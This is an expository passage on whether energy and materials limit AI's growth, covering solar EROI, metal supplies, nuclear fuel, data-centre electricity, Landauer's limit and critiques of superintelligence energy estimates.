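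None of this happened because helium was running out. Identified resources total about 40 billion cubic metres, some 210 years of output at the 2025 rate. Supply is less secure than this suggests, because most helium is a by-product of natural gas. If people stop burning gas, gas sales will no longer pay for extracting the helium, although some newly developed deposits contain helium without hydrocarbons.

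After that, helium would have to come from air. American plants produced 1.1 billion cubic metres of argon from air in 2025, and the air they processed must have contained at least 0.6 million cubic metres of helium. That is only about 1% of what the country uses, but the category that includes semiconductors and optical fibre takes just 17% of American helium, or nearly 9 million cubic metres. If those users recycled 90% of their helium, they would need about 0.9 million cubic metres of fresh helium a year, not much more than the argon plants' air contains. Closed-loop recycling systems were becoming more common even before the war. Helium from air would be expensive, but chipmakers could probably afford it long after balloon sellers and most welders had switched to something else.

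## Energy from sun, wind and water

Getting materials from poorer ores, scrap or air takes more energy than getting them from today's best deposits. Sunlight could supply that energy many times over. Within a few years, solar panels generate as much energy as it took to make them, so they can power the recovery of materials for new panels with energy to spare. It is less certain that people will build the equipment quickly enough, because factories, mines and ships still depend mostly on fossil fuels.

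### How large the flows are

People used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW). The table compares this with rough estimates of the natural energy flows.

| Flow | Total | What people could capture | Electricity generated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on land | 27,000 TW | 60 TW with panels on 1% of the land | 0.32 TW |
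| Wind | about 1,000 TW | 20–80 TW on land | 0.3 TW |
| Rivers | about 5 TW | 1.5–2 TW | 0.5 TW |

Of the three, only solar could comfortably meet all energy demand alone. Turbines slow the wind, so each row in a large wind farm leaves less energy for the rows behind it, and very large farms yield only about 1 watt per square metre of land. The energy available from rivers is limited by how much water falls on high ground and how far it descends, and people already use perhaps a third of the practical hydroelectric potential. The International Energy Agency's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* forecasts that hydropower will account for only 3% of new renewable capacity up to 2030.

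A demand of 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, somewhat more than the 788 TWh that all data centres used in 2025, would average 114 gigawatts (GW). A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons, so a panel that converts 20% of this yields 40 watts per square metre. Supplying 114 GW would therefore take roughly 2,900 square kilometres of panels, a little more than the area of Luxembourg. With gaps between the rows, the solar farms would cover two or three times that area.

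World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Meeting that demand at the same yield would take about 91,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Portugal.

These flows could power AI indefinitely at some size, but they would still limit its growth eventually. Energy use grew by 1.7% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass 60 TW in about 70 years, and in about 430 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches land.

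### How fast people are building

Solar generation grew more than tenfold from 256 TWh in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). It rose by 30% in 2025, an increase equal to three-quarters of the growth in electricity demand. Renewables generated 33.8% of the world's electricity that year, slightly more than coal. The IEA's figures, reported in Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026), put coal ahead until 2026, but the two sources were nearly level in both counts.

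Companies added 800 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, including more than 600 GW of solar and about 160 GW of wind, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) counted 693 GW, according to UNFCCC's *Renewable power generation records its fastest growth ever*. The totals probably differ mostly because one counts the rated power of solar panels and the other counts the smaller amount that the equipment can feed into the grid.

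The world's solar panels produce, on average, about an eighth of their rated power because of night, cloud and low sun. The 600 GW of capacity added in 2025 will therefore deliver an average of about 75 GW.

Growth in installations has paused, and the reported causes are policy, grids and trade barriers rather than a shortage of sunlight or metal. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA expects additions to fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW. China's solar installations fell by almost 55% in the first nine months of the year, after the government replaced fixed electricity prices with auctions, which made projects less profitable. Folha de S.Paulo's *Mundo gerará menos energia renovável pela primeira vez em cinco anos* (2026) reports that the head of IRENA also blamed inadequate grids and trade barriers.

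The IEA still forecasts 3.6 TW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If those panels averaged an eighth of their rated power, they would generate about 3,900 TWh a year, or 12% of current electricity demand.

### Net energy

Making a panel takes energy, so only part of its output is a gain. The size of the gain depends on energy return on investment (EROI), the ratio of energy delivered to energy spent. If a source delivers one unit of energy, people have to spend 1/EROI of it on building and running the next set of equipment. The share left for everything else is

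1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Share left | Total output needed to deliver one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 6 |

A fall in EROI from 30 to 10 reduces net energy only slightly, but a fall from 3 to 1.2 removes three-quarters of it. The Ecologist's *Fossil fuels and energy investment* calls this steep drop at low EROI the "net energy cliff".

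Energy payback time, T, is how long a device must run to return the energy used to make it. If the device lasts L years, its EROI is L/T. In most recent life-cycle studies, the payback time is 1 to 1.5 years for solar panels and less than a year for wind turbines. A panel with a payback time of 1.2 years that lasts 30 years has an EROI of 25.

However, those studies usually measure a panel's output by the fuel it saves. Suppose a panel generates 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity a year and making it takes 3.6 MWh of coal, gas and other primary energy. A power station burns about 3 MWh of fuel to generate 1 MWh of electricity, so the panel saves 3 MWh of fuel a year and takes 1.2 years to save as much energy as was used to make it. If we instead count 1 MWh of electricity as equal to 1 MWh of fuel, the panel takes 3.6 years to produce that much energy and its EROI is only 8.

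The first method is appropriate when a panel replaces fuel in a power station, and the second when its electricity replaces fuel joule for joule, as in some furnaces. Quoted EROIs of 25 and 8 may therefore describe the same panel, calculated by different methods.

### When growth uses up the gain

The formula 1 − 1/EROI applies to a fleet of solar panels that is maintained but not expanded. Expanding the fleet takes energy before the new panels produce any.

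Suppose the panels in use deliver P units a year and people expand the fleet by a fraction g each year. The additional panels will deliver gP a year, and making them takes T years' worth of that output, or gPT. This leaves P(1 − gT), which is a share of

1 − gT

This leaves out replacements, but a fleet that has grown quickly needs few of them because most of its panels are new. With steady growth and a fixed life of L years, the exact share is 1 − gT/(1 − e^(−gL)). When growth is fast, the exponential term nearly vanishes and the share is close to 1 − gT. As growth approaches zero, the share approaches 1 − T/L, which is again 1 − 1/EROI.

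| Growth a year | Share left if T = 1.2 years | Share left if T = 3.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 64% |
| 20% | 76% | 28% |
| 30% | 64% | −8% |

At 2025's growth rate of 30%, solar power either supplied a good deal of net energy or used slightly more than it produced, depending on how the energy is counted. The world could easily have covered that shortfall. Solar generation rose by 636 TWh, so even with an energy payback time of 3.6 years, the new panels took about 2,300 TWh of primary energy to make, or 1.4% of what the world used.

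The cost could be much more noticeable if solar had to replace fossil fuels quickly. Imagine a society that gets 100 units of energy a year from fossil fuels and replaces them evenly over N years, giving up one unit of fuel for each unit of solar. Building the panels takes 100T/N units each year:

| Length of transition | Annual cost if T = 1.2 years | Annual cost if T = 3.6 years |
|---|---|---|
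| 30 years | 4 units | 12 units |
| 10 years | 12 units | 36 units |
| 5 years | 24 units | 72 units |

After the transition, replacing panels that last 30 years takes 4 or 12 units of energy a year, the same as in the first row. A 30-year transition therefore uses no more energy each year than upkeep. A faster one temporarily leaves people with less usable energy if fossil fuel supply falls as quickly as solar rises. If mines and wells can keep producing for a few more years, they can supply the energy to build panels and prevent the dip, though people then burn more fuel. Closing wells saves the energy that drilling and refining would have used.

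*A Net Energy-based Analysis for a Climate-constrained Sustainable Energy Transition* (2015) modelled this trade-off for a world with 2,000 watts of net energy per person in 2100. It concluded that the rate of investment in renewable energy had to rise more than tenfold within three decades. Annual solar installations have since risen about twelvefold, from roughly 50 GW to more than 600 GW. The energy invested has risen less, because manufacturers now use much less energy per panel.

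### Disputes over EROI

Critics of renewable energy used to compare EROI figures measured at different stages of energy supply. The energy economist Paul Brockway told Eos, an Earth science magazine, that this was "like comparing apples and pears". The figure for fossil fuels, 30 or more, was for coal at the mine or oil at the well, while the figure for renewables, 5 or 10, was for electricity ready to use.

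A lot of energy is lost between the source and the use. *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?* (Furse, 2025) follows coal to a light bulb through three stages: primary energy (the coal), final energy (the electricity a customer buys) and useful energy (the light). In this example, only about 7% of the coal's exergy becomes light.

Aramendia, Brockway and Taylor (2024), in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, estimated that fossil fuels have an energy return on investment (EROI) of about 8.5:1 at the final stage but only 3.5:1 at the useful stage, because engines and boilers waste much of the energy in the fuel. Electric motors waste far less, so a renewable source of electricity needs a final-stage EROI of only about 4.6 to provide as much net useful energy as fossil fuels. Published estimates for renewable systems were above 4.6, even after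 allowing for calm and cloudy weather. This is probably the best answer to the fear that a renewable economy would have too little surplus energy.

There is still reasonable dispute about what an EROI should include. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) argues that an EROI for a whole power system should count storage, backup, grid connections, replacement parts and the electricity that operators discard when supply exceeds demand. It presents its framework as a benchmark rather than a model of the best possible future system.

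A rough calculation shows how much storage and discarded output could lower solar power's EROI. Suppose operators discard 20% of a solar farm's output and send half of the rest through batteries that lose 10% of it. Making a lithium-ion battery takes about 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of primary energy per kWh of capacity. If the battery lasts 5,000 cycles, that adds 0.06 kWh of primary energy for each kWh stored. The EROI of 25 then falls to about 16, and the EROI of 8 to about 5. The lower figure is barely above Aramendia and colleagues' 4.6, although they count inputs somewhat differently. It also leaves out the energy needed for grids and backup.

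Storing summer solar energy in batteries for winter would not work, because a battery charged once a year for 20 years would deliver only 20 kWh per kWh of capacity, a small fraction of the energy used to make it. Places with dark winters need reservoirs, wind, stored fuels, long power lines or many more solar panels than they would need in summer.

People also disagree about the lowest EROI that can sustain a complex society. The ecologist Charles Hall and colleagues proposed about 3:1 for oil in *What is the minimum EROI that a sustainable society must have?* (2009), a paper cited in *What Do EROIs Measure?* (2026). Below that ratio, they argued, too little energy would remain after refining and delivering the oil and maintaining the roads and vehicles needed to use it. Hall and other researchers later suggested that a society with advanced health care and a flourishing culture might need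 12:1 or more.

The higher threshold is hard to justify from net energy alone. When EROI falls from 14 to 7, the share of energy left for other uses falls only from 93% to 86%, a loss that better insulation and more efficient motors could make up. If Aramendia and colleagues are right, today's societies already manage with about 8.5:1 at the final stage. A threshold of 12:1 can make sense only if it refers to fuel at the mine or well, in which case it is of little use for judging solar electricity.

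Furse raises a slower problem. Companies tend to use the best wind and solar sites first, so returns should decline. This matters more for wind than for solar, because the power in wind rises with the cube of its speed. A site with winds of 6 metres per second has 42% as much power as one with winds of 8. A solar panel in Germany still gets about half as much sunlight as one in the Sahara, and sunny land is nowhere near running out.

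### Metals for the equipment

The energy and material problems are linked because mining metal for solar panels takes energy. A kilowatt of solar capacity, with its cables and transformers, contains roughly 4 kilograms of copper and generates about 1,100 kWh a year.

| Source of copper | Energy for 4 kg | Time for the panels to generate it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% ore | 52 kWh | 17 days |
| 0.1% ore | 190 kWh | 2 months |
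| Ordinary rock | 30,000 kWh | 27 years |

Solar power could easily continue with ores one-fifth as rich as today's. If its copper had to come from ordinary rock, however, it would not be sustainable, because mining the copper would take nearly all the energy the panels produced in their lifetime. Manufacturers would presumably switch most of the wiring to aluminium before that happened, since many power lines already use it.

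Studies of total demand disagree mainly about storage. In *Future demand for electricity generation materials under different climate mitigation scenarios* (2023), Seaver Wang and colleagues estimated the materials needed for power plants up to 2050 in 75 scenarios. Total demand stayed within reserves in all of them, although production of some materials, including neodymium and tellurium, might have to grow a lot. The study did not include batteries. Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland calculated in 2021 that reserves of copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium were too small for even one generation of equipment, assuming that wind and solar would need four weeks of battery storage.

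The amount of lithium needed depends mostly on how much storage is assumed. Twelve hours of storage for the world's electricity would be about 44 TWh, which would take 4.4 million tonnes of lithium at 0.1 kilograms per kWh. Lithium reserves are about 30 million tonnes. Four weeks of storage would take nearly 250 million tonnes, but lithium batteries are impractical for storing electricity that long, for the same reason that they can't store summer solar power for winter. Companies also sell sodium-ion batteries, which need no lithium.

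Short-term storage is growing fast. Ember estimates that companies installed 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, 46% more than the year before, while battery costs fell by 45%. Those batteries, used once a day, could move 14% of the year's new solar generation from midday to other hours. In Chile and Australia, the share was over 50%.

Silver is a tighter constraint on today's panels. Manufacturers print silver lines on each cell to collect the current, using about 10 milligrams per watt. At that rate, the 600 GW installed in 2025 used 6,000 tonnes, nearly a quarter of what mines produce in a year. Generating all of today's electricity from these panels would take around 290,000 tonnes, or more than eleven years of mine output.

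Copper can replace the silver, which looks indispensable mainly because it has been affordable. Copper conducts almost as well, but it corrodes more easily and damages the cell if it spreads into the silicon, so manufacturers have to add a barrier layer. Some already sell panels with copper contacts.

Old solar panels contain about 200 grams of silver per tonne, comparable to many silver ores, but the silver is sealed under glass and plastic. Recyclers usually remove the aluminium frame and crush the rest for its glass. European law requires them to recover 85% of a panel's weight, and they can come close to that with glass and aluminium alone while losing all the silver. Recycling also can't supply much material yet because most panels are only a few years old. The silver installed in 2025 will not become scrap until about 2055.

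### Murphy's objection

The scarcest part of a system limits the whole system. The physicist Tom Murphy argues in *Inexhaustible Flows?* that the endless supply of sunlight is irrelevant because people can capture it only with equipment made from materials that run out.

He compares solar panels with the human body, which gets about 97% of its mass from air and water. The rest is about 2 kilograms of minerals, such as calcium and phosphorus, that circulate through soil and living things without any mining. A body runs on about 135 watts, or roughly 70 watts per kilogram of minerals. A solar panel manages about 3 watts per kilogram. Murphy also quotes US government figures for the materials that go into different power plants:

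| Source | Tons of material per TWh |
|---|---|
| Gas plant, without fuel | 572 |
| Coal plant, without fuel | 1,185 |
| Human body (Murphy's estimate) | 2,600 |
| Wind | 10,260 |
| Hydroelectric | 14,068 |
| Solar | 16,447 |

He expects recycling to "disappoint". If people stopped mining or ran out of affordable ore, the stock of materials would shrink until one of them became too scarce to sustain the industry. Recovering a larger share would take more energy, which would require more panels and more materials.

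The comparison with the body is weaker than it looks. Murphy guesses that a complete solar system, including supports and storage, delivers 1 or 2 watts per kilogram. Over a 30-year life, that is 1,900 to 3,800 tons per TWh, about the same as for the human body and less than a quarter of the figure in the table. The government figures may describe older, heavier designs. The table also leaves out fuel. By Murphy's numbers, a TWh of heat takes 143,000 tons of coal, and a power station needs more than twice that to produce a TWh of electricity.

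His main argument, though, is that technology loses materials that nature would recycle, and this does not depend on tonnage. The best reply is that a solar farm's mass is mostly glass, steel, aluminium and concrete, whose ingredients are among the most common in the Earth's crust. Manufacturers can replace lost material of this kind for a very long time. The scarce ingredients are mostly there to improve performance, and engineers can design many of them out, as with silver.

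Extra recycling is also less self-defeating than Murphy suggests. Even if it tripled the energy needed to make a panel, from 1.2 years of the panel's output to 3.6, a panel that lasted 30 years would still leave 88% of its output for other uses. Murphy's argument may be right over millions of years, the timescale of the ecosystems he admires. Over the next few centuries, it is a reason to choose common materials rather than to expect the industry to fail.

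### Heat and transport without oil

The "great energy descent" essay objects that people could run short of affordable energy while they are still building the renewable replacement. Nearly all trucks, ships and planes burn oil, and making steel, cement and glass requires very high temperatures. A renewable system would also have to be larger than the present one to make up for the energy lost in storage and in making fuels such as hydrogen.

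Electricity provides only about 22% of the energy that final customers use, and renewables are spreading slowly in transport and heating. They supply 4% of the energy for transport and 14% of the world's heat, and the IEA expected these shares to reach only 6% and 18% by 2030, according to ESG Post's *Global renewable power capacity set to more than double by 2030*. Every major energy source, including coal, oil and gas, set a record in 2025. So far, renewables have mostly added to fossil energy rather than replaced it.

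Most of the uses the essay lists have substitutes, at different stages of development. Electric furnaces already melt scrap steel at over 1,600 °C, and aluminium smelters run on electricity. Hydrogen can replace coal in removing oxygen from iron ore, which takes about 3.5 MWh of electricity per tonne of steel. Making all the world's ore-based steel this way would take roughly 4,900 TWh a year, or 15% of the electricity the world now generates.

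Solar panels and chips both need silicon. Manufacturers make it by heating quartz in electric furnaces with carbon, usually from coal, to remove the oxygen. Some factories in Brazil use charcoal instead, so this step can continue without fossil fuels.

Long-distance shipping is harder to power with renewable electricity. Ships burn about 300 million tonnes of fuel a year, and making an equivalent amount from electricity at 50% efficiency would take nearly 7,000 TWh. Shipping would become more expensive but remain affordable for valuable cargo. A million A100 cards weigh only 1,500 tonnes, so the price of AI hardware would hardly change, but moving ore, steel and food would cost more.

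The strongest reply to the essay is that we don't need to replace all the energy in fossil fuels, because Evans and Nam report that about two-thirds of it is lost as waste heat. They reproduce an estimate in which 105 units of energy go into transport and only 20 move people or goods. Electric vehicles that turned 80% of their electricity into motion would need 25 units to do the same work. The fossil fuels the world uses each year contain about 144,000 TWh. If electric equipment averaged 70% efficiency, replacing the useful third would take roughly 70,000 TWh of electricity a year, a little over twice today's supply.

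Even so, wind and solar together grew by only about 840 TWh in 2025. At that pace, adding 70,000 TWh would take more than 80 years even if energy demand stopped growing, longer than the 50 to 70 years the essay gives for past energy transitions. The optimistic case therefore depends on annual installations growing again after 2026. If they quadrupled in the next fifteen years, as they have before in much less time, a transition within a few decades would be realistic.

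The essay, published in 2022, suggested that oil production might never return to its level of November 2018, but annual supply reached a new high in 2025. The crisis in the Middle East then raised the cost of generating electricity and led some regions to introduce emergency conservation measures, but the IEA still expected electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026.

Available energy could still decline enough to delay AI, particularly if several fuel shocks coincide with a long slump in installations. The essay puts the probability of a decline in available energy above 85%, which looks much too high given how fast solar has grown and how much of the energy in fossil fuels is wasted.

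### What nuclear power adds

Nuclear plants run at night and in calm weather, take little land and need far less material per unit of energy than wind or solar farms. They generated slightly more electricity than solar in 2025. They would be especially useful in places with dark winters and little hydroelectric power, but each takes 10 to 15 years to build, by the essay's estimate.

Nuclear reactors use up a finite supply of uranium. Known resources of about 8 million tonnes would last roughly 120 years at the present rate of use, but only about ten if ordinary reactors generated all the world's electricity. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel, could get around 60 times as much energy from each tonne. The sea holds another 4.5 billion tonnes at about 3 parts per billion. Researchers have extracted small amounts with absorbent fibres left in ocean currents, which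 avoids the cost of pumping the water. Nobody does this commercially because mined uranium is much cheaper.

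## How much energy AI needs

Data centres use less than 3% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for only part of that. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence doesn't inherently take much power, and today's chips are far from the physical limits of efficiency. Energy is therefore unlikely to prevent AI development, but it will limit how large AI can grow, possibly quite soon. AI's power use has roughly doubled each year, and ten more doublings would take it past the world's total energy use today.

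### Making, training and running

Factories use energy to make AI chips, developers use it to train a model (adjusting billions of numbers until the model fits a vast amount of data), and data centres use it to run the finished model for users, which researchers call inference.

Making the chips probably takes the least energy. Coignion and colleagues put the carbon footprint of producing one graphics card at about 300 kilograms. If all of that came from electricity that emits half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour (kWh), making the card would take about 600 kWh. An H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, draws about 1.3 kilowatts on average during training, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so it uses 600 kWh in under three weeks. This leaves out the energy for making the rest of the server and the building, but even several times 600 kWh would be small compared with what the card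 uses in three years of running.

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Epoch multiplied 246 million hours of H100 chip use by the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, roughly doubled that to cover the servers' other equipment, and added 20% for cooling and power conversion. It then took 75% of the total, because chips in training rarely run at full power. The number of hours is the least certain input, since it rests on vague public statements by xAI. Other companies may have done larger runs without publishing the details.

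The final training run uses only part of the energy needed to develop a model, because companies also train many experimental models that they never release. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI. If xAI's work followed the same pattern, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh.

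Answering one simple question takes very little energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy for developing the model. But if a billion people each sent five such messages a day, in about 100 days they would use as much energy as it took to train Grok 4. Other tasks take far more energy per request. Coignion and colleagues estimate that generating a short video takes about 24 watt-hours on the graphics card, and about 100 once idle time, cooling and training are included. In their model of the whole AI video industry in 2026, generating videos takes two-thirds of the electricity and training takes one-third.

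### How much electricity data centres use

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their consumption grew by 17% from 2024, while that of AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Global electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total.

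The previous section used a higher figure for 2025, 788 TWh. Few operators publish their consumption, so estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the number of servers and how much they are used. Even the higher figure is under 3% of the world's electricity.

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, citing the agency's November 2026 outlook.

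AI equipment worldwide could draw about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is comparable to New York State's peak demand. The largest single site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists its computing hardware at about 1.04 GW, and the largest site under construction at 2.26 GW on completion in 2028.

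Epoch AI finds that AI hardware does about 40% more computation per unit of energy each year, which doubles its efficiency roughly every two years. But the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the power needed to train a leading model has still doubled annually. Longer runs and simpler arithmetic probably account for much of the remaining difference between the growth in computation and the growth in power.

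Software is improving too. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, which it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Total consumption still rises because people use AI more and give it harder tasks. In Coignion and colleagues' main scenario, the electricity used for AI video grows 74-fold between 2026 and 2030, even though chips and software improve. The number of videos grows only about 13-fold, but each video takes much more energy because videos become longer and sharper. If people's demands stayed at their 2026 level, the same improvements would cut electricity use by about two-fifths.

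### The physical minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A simple example is a box that holds one gas molecule and has a removable wall down the middle. The molecule's position stores one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule to the left side without knowing where it started. One way is to remove the wall and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half of the box.

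This is the same compression that separated the nitrogen from the argon earlier, which took RT ln 2, or about 1.7 kilojoules, per mole of gas. For one molecule instead of a mole, the minimum is

W = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

Today's computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing bits. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. It used 310 GWh, or 2.2 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, including cooling. One operation involves many logic gates and might erase about 1,000 bits, for which Landauer's minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. By this rough estimate, the data centre used about 800,000 times the minimum. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing the gap would take about 40 years.

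Ordinary chips will probably never get close to Landauer's minimum energy. A switch that used so little would be unreliable, because the random motion of its own atoms could flip it. If an energy barrier E holds a bit in place, heat flips the bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each opportunity. Reducing this probability to one in 10²⁰ takes a barrier of 46 kT, about 66 times Landauer's minimum. Chips also use much of their energy to move data between memory and processor, which Landauer's formula doesn't cover.

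The minimum energy applies only to erasing information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle keep its intermediate results and later undo the calculation step by step, so that it never has to erase them. Such a machine approaches zero energy use only if it runs very slowly, and nobody has built a useful one at scale.

### The brain and Kurzweil's claim

The brain is more persuasive evidence than Landauer's formula that intelligence can run on little energy, because it is a working example. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* points out that the brain uses about 20 watts, less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. Over 30 years, that is about 5 megawatt-hours. Training Grok 4 took about 60,000 times as much energy, although a trained model can serve millions of people at once,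 whereas every brain has to learn for itself.

Comparing the efficiency of brains and chips requires a guess at how much computation a brain does. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, though he thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. By his central estimate, the brain does about 110 times as much computation per joule as the Grok 4 data centre did. His full range implies anything from roughly equal efficiency to an 11,000-fold advantage for the brain.

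So capable computation can take very little power, but we can't infer from the brain whether silicon chips can be as efficient, or how soon. A brain also can't work alone. The whole body uses roughly five times as much power as the brain, and the world economy uses about 2,300 watts per person.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), his book on the exponential growth of technology, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computation needs very little matter and energy, so a shortage of either won't stop its growth for a long time. He is right about what physics allows, but his argument leaves out a lot as a forecast of what AI will use.

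First, computing needs much more than the chips. Epoch AI found that graphics cards account for only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, and the rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses. An A100's chips weigh very little compared with its copper heatsink. Second, Kurzweil's claim doesn't cover how quickly engineers will approach the minimum, and metal separation shows that real processes can remain far above theirs. Most importantly, total energy use can be large even if each computation uses little. Chips are far more efficient than in 2005, but people do so much more computing that it uses more energy overall.

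### Stiefel and Coggan's forecast

Two neuroscientists, Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that an AI far more intelligent than people would need so much power that it was highly unlikely to emerge from current types of computer. Their estimate is

E = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the power of a human brain, f is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same work, G is the number of brains the AI must match, and s is how far it must surpass them.

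The estimate uses 12 watts for the brain. It sets G at 8 billion, the number of people alive, because human achievements come from groups. It sets s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. These inputs matter much less than f, which it sets at 2.7 × 10¹³.

Stiefel and Coggan took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one the same way would take 2.7 GW. They give the ratio of this to a brain's power, 12 watts, as 9 × 10⁸. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, and multiplying the ratio by that gives 2.7 × 10¹³. The ratio seems to be miscalculated, because 2.7 GW divided by 12 watts is 2.3 × 10⁸, but correcting it would lower the final answer only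 by a factor of four.

The equation then gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 65 million times the sunlight Earth absorbs. Surpassing just one brain by a factor of three would take 970 terawatts (TW), about 50 times the world's current energy use.

The paper accepted that an AI needn't copy a brain's biology, but held that it must still do the same amount of computation, and didn't count clever programming as a shortcut. It allowed that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, which would still leave a very large total. It compared the problem to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. The comparison supports the opposite view, because a car pulls the cart without simulating the ox's muscles. A detailed simulation of an ox would use a great deal of energy without moving the cart.

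AI's progress since 2023 suggests that Stiefel and Coggan's value of f is far too high. By their equation, matching a single human brain takes 324 TW, so all the AI hardware in the world at the end of 2025 would have matched only about a ten-thousandth of one brain. Yet AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. At Stiefel and Coggan's figure of 12 watts, a brain uses about 96 watt-hours in an eight-hour day. If f were right, a computer would need 2,600 TWh to do the same work, or 9% of the world's annual electricity. An agent that kept eight H100s fully busy for eight hours would use about 80 kWh. The real figure is probably lower, because agents usually share their chips with other users.

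Stiefel and Coggan's forecast about superintelligence depended on computers needing trillions of times more energy than brains for the same mental work. Computers don't need that much more energy for a large and growing range of work. Stiefel and Coggan could fairly reply that nobody has built superintelligence and that they explicitly excluded success in limited domains, but this only partly answers the objection.

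Their equation is still useful with better inputs. The table compares their f with the factor of 110 from Carlsmith's central estimate. The second case uses 20 watts for the brain, and both use an s of 3.

| Brains to match | Power with f = 2.7 × 10¹³ | Power with f = 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 TW | 6.6 kilowatts |
| 10 million (roughly the world's researchers) | 9.7 × 10²¹ watts | 66 GW |
| 8 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts | 53 TW |

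Surpassing all human brains combined would take nearly three times the world's energy supply, even with the lower factor. This is a real limit for today's hardware, but an odd requirement for a superintelligence, since most of what eight billion brains do has nothing to do with solving hard problems. Matching all the world's researchers would take about twice the power capacity that AI had at the end of 2025. The factor f is also falling. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a factor of 110 would fall to 1 in about 14 years.

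### What limits growth now

AI companies are short of certain components and, in some places, electricity. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the main supply bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging (the process that joins a processor and its memory into one unit). None of these is a sign that a material is running out.

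Grid connections are slow partly because data centres cluster in a few regions and need a lot of power at one point. Many American developers have responded by planning their own gas-fired power stations. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. It would be hard for every developer to do this, because turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up. The IEA also calculates that a data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% extra generating capacity to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The load from AI servers can change by more than half of their rated power within a second.

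The memory in short supply is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

A power shortage may be easier to solve with money than a chip shortage, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. At 8 to 20 cents per kWh, the electricity cost $25–62 million, or 5–13% of the total. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay well above the normal price for power. Data centres could also use the grid's spare capacity, an option Ostrovsky describes. American grids have enough power plants to meet demand in the few busiest hours of the year, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. If data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the grid could supply another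 76 GW. Operators don't yet do this on a large scale, because interrupting a training run is technically difficult.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that energy is unlikely to stop the growth of computing this decade, because American power projects are probably enough for training runs of around 10 GW. On current trends, the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4–16 GW. No single American power plant is much larger than 7 GW, but developers could spread one run over several sites.

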